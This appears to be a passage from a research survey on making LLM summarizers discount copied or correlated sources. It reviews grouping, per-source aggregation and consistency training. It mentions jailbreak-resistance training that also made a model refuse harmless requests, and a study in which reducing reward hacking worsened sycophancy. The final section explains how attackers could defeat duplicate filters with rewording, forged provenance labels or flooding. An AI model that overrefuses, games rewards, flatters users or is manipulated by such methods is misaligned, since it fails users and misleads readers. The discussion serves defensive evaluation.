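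Liu and colleagues measured how much grouping errors distort the answers of four small models, using 66 claims and 138 questions from existing collections. They presented 160 words supporting one answer as either one record or four, with the words in the same order. When all the words came from one source, splitting them into four records raised the probability of that answer by 10.27 to 32.66 percentage points. When the words came from four sources, merging them into one record lowered it by 9.13 to 31.79 points.

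The two ranges are almost the same, which suggests that the models responded mainly to the number of records and little to whether the sources differed. Some of the effect probably came from the extra labels and formatting. In a stricter test, every prompt had the same six labelled slots and the same length, and the words filled either one slot or four. Filling four slots still had more influence than filling one in all 16 comparisons, but only by 0.63 to 13.33 points.

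Correct grouping also doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. In another test, Liu and colleagues wrote four texts in different genres from one marketing brief for a fictional product. Presenting them as four records instead of one increased support for the product by 10 to 27 points in three models but reduced it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. With four independent texts, using separate records raised Qwen3-8B's support by 41 points when the texts were in one order and lowered it by 50 when they were in the other. A developer therefore still has to test how each model responds to the grouping.

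### What the text can't show

Hashes and MinHash, a fast way of estimating word overlap, missed every group of reworded marketing texts. Software that compared sentence meanings found the groups and kept the independent texts apart. But Liu and colleagues built the texts from structured templates, so they treat the result as a basic check rather than evidence that the method works on real web pages.

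They also prove a limit that better software can't overcome, similar to Bara's result about agreeing reports. A rule that uses only the text can always recover the right groups if and only if identical texts always have identical histories. News stories don't meet this condition, because two identical articles could come from one reporter copying another or from both reporters working through the budget independently.

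The software therefore needs evidence from outside the text, such as a news agency credit, a trial registration number or the time each page appeared. Even that evidence may be inconclusive. If wrong splits and wrong merges do about equal harm, as they did in this experiment, the software should merge two records when they are more likely than not to share a source. A medical reviewer worried about missing a second trial might require stronger evidence before merging.

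### Reading each source separately

Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes a design that can give partial credit. A model reads one source at a time and returns its conclusion, a reliability category, its reasons and a record of where the information came from. Fixed arithmetic then combines the conclusions. For a group of n related sources, Wu multiplies each one's contribution to the log odds by

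1 / [1 + ρ(n − 1)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the sources' conclusions once the truth is fixed. The formula is another form of the earlier one for the effective number of sources. Suppose six reports agree, each is right 65 percent of the time, and the prior odds are even. If the reports are independent, the probability that their shared conclusion is true is about 98 percent. With ρ at 0.5, they count as 1.7 reports and the probability is about 74 percent. With ρ at 1, it is 65 percent.

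Wu also shows why counting votes can mislead. Suppose a source reports a problem 90 percent of the time when it exists and 20 percent of the time when it doesn't, and one case in five has the problem. If two of three sources report it, the probability that it exists is 39 percent. If two of six do, the probability is about 0.1 percent, because the other four looked for it and didn't find it. A rule that requires only two votes would treat these cases alike.

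This reasoning applies only to sources that considered the question. Most residents who write about the library have never thought about whose building the library's boiler heats, so their silence isn't evidence against the resident who has.

Wu derived the discount but hasn't tested it. The working system Wu describes still adds up hand-chosen weights, and one of its evaluations used only 33 cases. The system also gives the model summaries of earlier sources, so a claim in the first document can affect how the model reads the sixth.

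### Training a student to match a teacher

Changing the model may help when software can't clean the text reliably. The method in *Whose Facts Win?* starts with two versions of one model. The researchers freeze the first, called the teacher, and train the second, called the student. The teacher reads two conflicting tables, each appearing once. The student reads the same prompt and also a version in which one table appears twice. Training reduces this quantity:

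loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repeats, student without repeats) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repeats, student with repeats)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a choice between A and B, where the teacher gives A probability p and the student gives it q,

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

D is zero when the two agree. The first term of the loss keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the original model's, and the second makes its answers to repeated prompts match the answers it should give without repeats.

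Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 70 percent. The student gives it 72 percent without repeats but 40 percent when the social media table appears twice. The two divergences are 0.001 and 0.184, so the loss is 0.147, nearly all of it from the second divergence. If training raises the 40 percent to 65 percent, the loss falls to about 0.005.

The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B on 1,500 pairs of tables about 12 fictional people, places and things, with newspapers and individuals as sources. They then trained it briefly on the first term alone to restore more of its original preferences. They tested it on 361 other subjects, with government bodies and social media users as sources.

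In conflicts between a government table and one with no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2 percent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model's preference for the government table fell less, from 29.6 to 21.5 points, retaining 72.5 percent of its original size. These figures reflect both the training and a prompt about credibility, so they don't isolate the effect of the training.

The setting was also narrow. The model was small, it had to choose A or B without reasoning, and removing duplicate tables beforehand would have solved the problem, as the researchers acknowledge. More importantly for summaries, the training pairs included no case where extra evidence should change the answer, so a student could reduce the second term to zero by ignoring all agreement, including agreement between six accountants.

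### Consistency training

The teacher-student setup is an example of consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer when only something irrelevant changes. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, writes the goal as f(g(x)) = f(x), where x is a prompt, f(x) is the model's answer and g is the irrelevant change, such as adding a copy.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions of consistency training. The first takes the model's answer to a plain prompt and trains the model to give that answer when the prompt also contains a user's wrong opinion or a jailbreak. The second trains the model's internal activations to match across the two prompts. The first version cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 percent, but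 it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous.

Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might learn to ignore too much. Consistency training can also preserve bad answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that methods that reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, made sycophancy worse. The paper attributes this to the sycophantic answers already being consistent. Similarly, if a summarizer gives a single press release too much weight, training it to ignore copies would preserve that error.

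In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) looked for the side effect that Irpan and colleagues feared. They trained two small models with four consistency methods, using multiple-choice questions with hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less. But on questions that a model got wrong without help, a correct hint lost about as much influence as a wrong one.

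The effect of training also depended on where the hint appeared. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method that matches internal numbers removed 82 percent of the influence of wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17 percent of the influence of equally strong hints placed after them. Placing the training hints in several positions improved results for hints at the end of the prompt, but in Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the front. Changing the training targets to reflect whether the hint was right mostly weakened the whole effect.

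The test may have been too hard for selective learning. A model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for judging whether a bare hint is good. But with copies, if the context shows where each report came from, the model can learn to ignore reprints and still count new work. A developer who tests only with copies would miss the damage that Gupta and colleagues found, so developers should also test with real agreement and vary the positions of both.

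### Training with known sources

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes real agreement in the training itself. Its prompts describe invented yes-or-no questions, such as whether a valve is open. Each prompt states whether a report relays an earlier one or gives a new observation, and how often each source was right in the past. This is enough to calculate the exact probability of each answer.

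Suppose a source was right in seven of eight earlier cases. If nothing else is known about it, its next observation has an 80 percent chance of being right, so it multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by four. Relaying that observation eight times doesn't change the odds any further. A second observation from the same source multiplies them by only three, because if the source is worse than its record suggests, both observations are less reliable. A first observation from a different source with the same record would multiply them by four.

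The researchers built 14 versions of each scenario, some with relays, some with new observations and some with both. The training combines four losses:

loss = task + 4 × invariance + 2 × update + order

The task loss compares the model's answers with the exact probabilities in seven of the versions. The invariance loss penalizes any change in the answer after a relay or an irrelevant report. The update loss penalizes a change of the wrong size after new evidence, including evidence that arrives after a series of relays. The order loss penalizes answers that differ when the same reports are reordered.

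Huang and colleagues compared the full method with training on the task loss alone, using Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. It reduced errors in the response to new evidence by 41 to 44 percent and drift after eight relays by 89 to 91 percent. In Qwen3-4B, the remaining drift would move a probability from 50 to about 52 percent, compared with 73 percent with the task loss alone.

They also checked that the models hadn't just stopped responding to everything. In one pair of prompts, the same author reported the same result, as a relay in one prompt and as a new observation in the other. After task training, Qwen3-4B's responses to the two prompts differed by only about 3 percent of the correct amount, compared with about 78 percent after the full method. Some of the improvement may come from extra examples, since the full method trained on 13 versions of each scenario and task training on seven. The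 results are also limited to small models and labels that were always correct.

### Fewer revisits without better judgment

The trained remedy in GraphEcho shows how a model can improve on one measure of repetition without improving on another. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to explore a network of linked evidence, using this reward:

reward = verdict + 0.4 × count + 0.4 × coverage − 0.4 × echo − 0.05 × cost

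The verdict term is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The count term rewards the model for reporting how many distinct sources it found, and the coverage term rewards it for finding more of them. The echo term is the share of the model's moves that return to evidence it has already seen, and the cost term is the share of its allowed moves that it uses.

The table compares the trained model with three options that require fewer resources. The last column comes from a separate test without exploration and shows the rise in the model's confidence, in percentage points, when one study appeared through five routes instead of one.

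| Method | Correct verdicts | Distinct sources found | Moves that revisited evidence | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | 42.5% | 87.7% | 42.0% | 7.5 |
| Labels and an instruction to count sources | 42.1% | 86.9% | 41.7% | 7.2 |
| Software groups the routes first | 83.3% | 95.9% | 0% | 0.1 |
| Training | 87.1% | 80.5% | 4.2% | 7.4 |

Training more than doubled the share of correct verdicts, but the model still became more confident when it saw one study five times. It had learned to explore more efficiently, and partly to stop sooner, but not to discount copies. Grouping the routes in software almost eliminated this increase in confidence, with accuracy within four points of the trained model's.

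Both methods were less accurate than the untrained model on a collection of real scientific claims, the trained model by 3.6 points and the grouped version by about 17. Each claim had only one source document, so neither method could gain from counting sources correctly. The results do show that removing repeats can lower accuracy even when the repeats add no evidence, perhaps because reading a text a second time helps some models understand it.

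### From answers to summaries

All these methods train models to choose an answer or give a probability. Nobody seems to have trained a summarizer to ignore copies while responding to new sources, though several systems use parts of this approach. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) removes some documents that share a social attribute and has the model summarize the set again. It then trains the model to prefer the summary that represents the groups most evenly. *A BART-based approach with hierarchical strategy for Vietnamese abstractive multi-document summarization* (2026) shuffles the documents but keeps the target summary the same, so the model learns to ignore their order.

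Other work changes the prompt or the scoring. *REFER* (2025) prompts models to think in frequencies, such as how many cases out of 100 show a given outcome. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) has a judge score how completely a summary covers the important opinions and flag opinions that the source reviews don't support.

*Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that would be a good base for a copy-resistant summarizer. It extracts claims from the documents, groups those with the same meaning, and links every sentence in the summary to the passages it is based on. A reader can then see that six articles contain the £40,000 claim. Grouping by source as well would show that all six rely on one press release.

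Applying these ideas to copies is an extrapolation, so it needs its own test. The test could start with a small set of documents about the library and add one thing at a time.

| Added to the documents | What should change in the summary | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of the savings story | At most, the number of papers that printed it | Confidence in the £40,000 figure, and all other important points |
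| Five paraphrases under different names | The same as for copies | The same as for copies |
| An accountant's separate estimate of £40,000 | The number of independent estimates, and confidence in the figure | All other important points |
| A separate estimate of £10,000 | The summary reports the disagreement | The first estimate and its source |
| 500 more verified signatures on a campaign letter | The number of people who oppose the closure | The number of arguments, and confidence in the budget figures |
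| One letter pointing out that the boiler heats the clinic | The summary includes the problem | The reported number of opponents |

The last test should run with and without copies of the savings story, because an important point that appears once is easiest to lose when copies fill the context. Some pairs of documents should differ only in a phrase, such as "according to the council's press release" or "according to our own check of the accounts". The test should also vary where the copies appear and include a version that replaces them with unrelated text of the same length.

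### Scoring two imaginary summarizers

To score a summary, a person or another model could read it without the original documents and say how many independent estimates seem to support the £40,000 figure. The error is the gap between that number and the correct one, divided by the larger of the two. It is 5/6 whether the reader infers six estimates when there was one or infers one when there were six, so the score penalizes overcounting and ignoring real agreement equally.

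The score for each summary could then be

score = 1 − counting error − 0.5 if the summary omits the boiler

The 0.5 is arbitrary. A council that cared more about costly surprises than about the strength of the evidence would make it larger.

Suppose summarizer A treats every document as a separate source, except for a few obvious paraphrases, and gives more space to claims that appear more often. Summarizer B always writes as though each claim had one source. Both read a set of documents containing one savings estimate and one letter about the boiler, plus the additions in the table.

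| Added to the documents | Correct number of estimates | A's number | B's number | A includes the boiler | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies | 1 | 6 | 1 | No | −0.33 | 1 |
| Five paraphrases | 1 | 4 | 1 | No | −0.25 | 1 |
| Two new estimates | 3 | 3 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 0.33 |
| Five new estimates | 6 | 6 | 1 | No | 0.50 | 0.17 |

B always includes the boiler. On the two tests with copies, B averages a perfect 1 and A averages −0.29. On the two tests with new estimates, B averages 0.25 and A averages 0.75. A developer who tested only with copies would choose B without learning that it can't distinguish one accountant's estimate from the estimates of six accountants.

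Over all four tests, B scores 0.63 and A scores 0.23, but most of that difference comes from the boiler. On counting alone they are almost tied, with average errors of 0.38 and 0.40. An overall average does not show that they fail in opposite ways, so it would be better to report the two kinds of test separately and require a minimum score on each.

The correct number of estimates can be a fraction. If three accountants relied on the same faulty heating bill, their estimates might count as 1.5 independent ones under Wu's discount. The test's author would have to know how correlated the estimates are, which is easy for invented documents and hard for real ones.

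The same score could be used as a training reward, with equal numbers of tests where the count should and shouldn't change. A method closer to *Whose Facts Win?* could give the teacher one record per source, with the sources labelled, and give the student the original pile. When a new accountant's estimate is added to the pile, the teacher would receive it too, so the target would change with the evidence. The training should compare the facts and source counts in the teacher's and student's summaries rather than their exact words, since good summaries can be worded differently.

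A developer would still need to check what each part of the reward does, because the parts can interact in ways that their names don't suggest. In GraphEcho, removing the reward for finding more sources led the model to find more of them, by about 10 percentage points.

### Disguised copies, forged sources and lost agreement

Someone who knows how the filter works can reword each copy until it falls below the threshold. Comparing meanings instead of words makes this harder, but it also increases the risk of merging honest reports. If six accountants study the same budget and reach the same figure, their reports will mean nearly the same thing, so they could be mistaken for copies even though their agreement is what makes them valuable.

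Labels help only if they are true. The models that Huang and colleagues trained give much more weight to a report labeled in the prompt as a new observation. An attacker who writes "based on our own investigation" on every copy could recover much of the influence that the training removed. Plain repetition no longer works, but adding a false label takes so little effort that the training makes the attack only slightly harder.

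The label should therefore come from someone other than the document's author. A trial registry can confirm that two papers describe the same patients, and council staff can check whether a letter's sender exists. Liu and colleagues separate the group label, which only shows which records belong together, from verified information about who wrote them. The software also needs a way to mark a document's source as unknown. If it treats every unknown source as independent, anonymous copies will count in full, but if it treats them all as one source, separate anonymous witnesses will count as only one.

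An attacker can also exploit the filter to hide real agreement. Suppose an independent audit finds that closing the library would save only £10,000. Someone who wants the closure could paste the audit's wording into dozens of low-quality pages. A filter that groups these pages with the audit might keep one of them instead of the audit, or label the whole group as spam. False claims that the audit was copied from a campaign leaflet could have a similar effect.

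Honest people can trigger the same failure. If forty parents use one template to report that the library's lift trapped them, each report describes a separate incident, but a filter that counts the template once would record only one.

Because of these risks, the software should keep the documents it groups and record why it grouped them. The summary could then report that forty people described being trapped in the lift, all using the same form, or that six newspapers gave the £40,000 figure and none mentioned checking it. This wouldn't stop a determined forger, but readers could see how the software grouped the documents and open the originals if they doubted the grouping.
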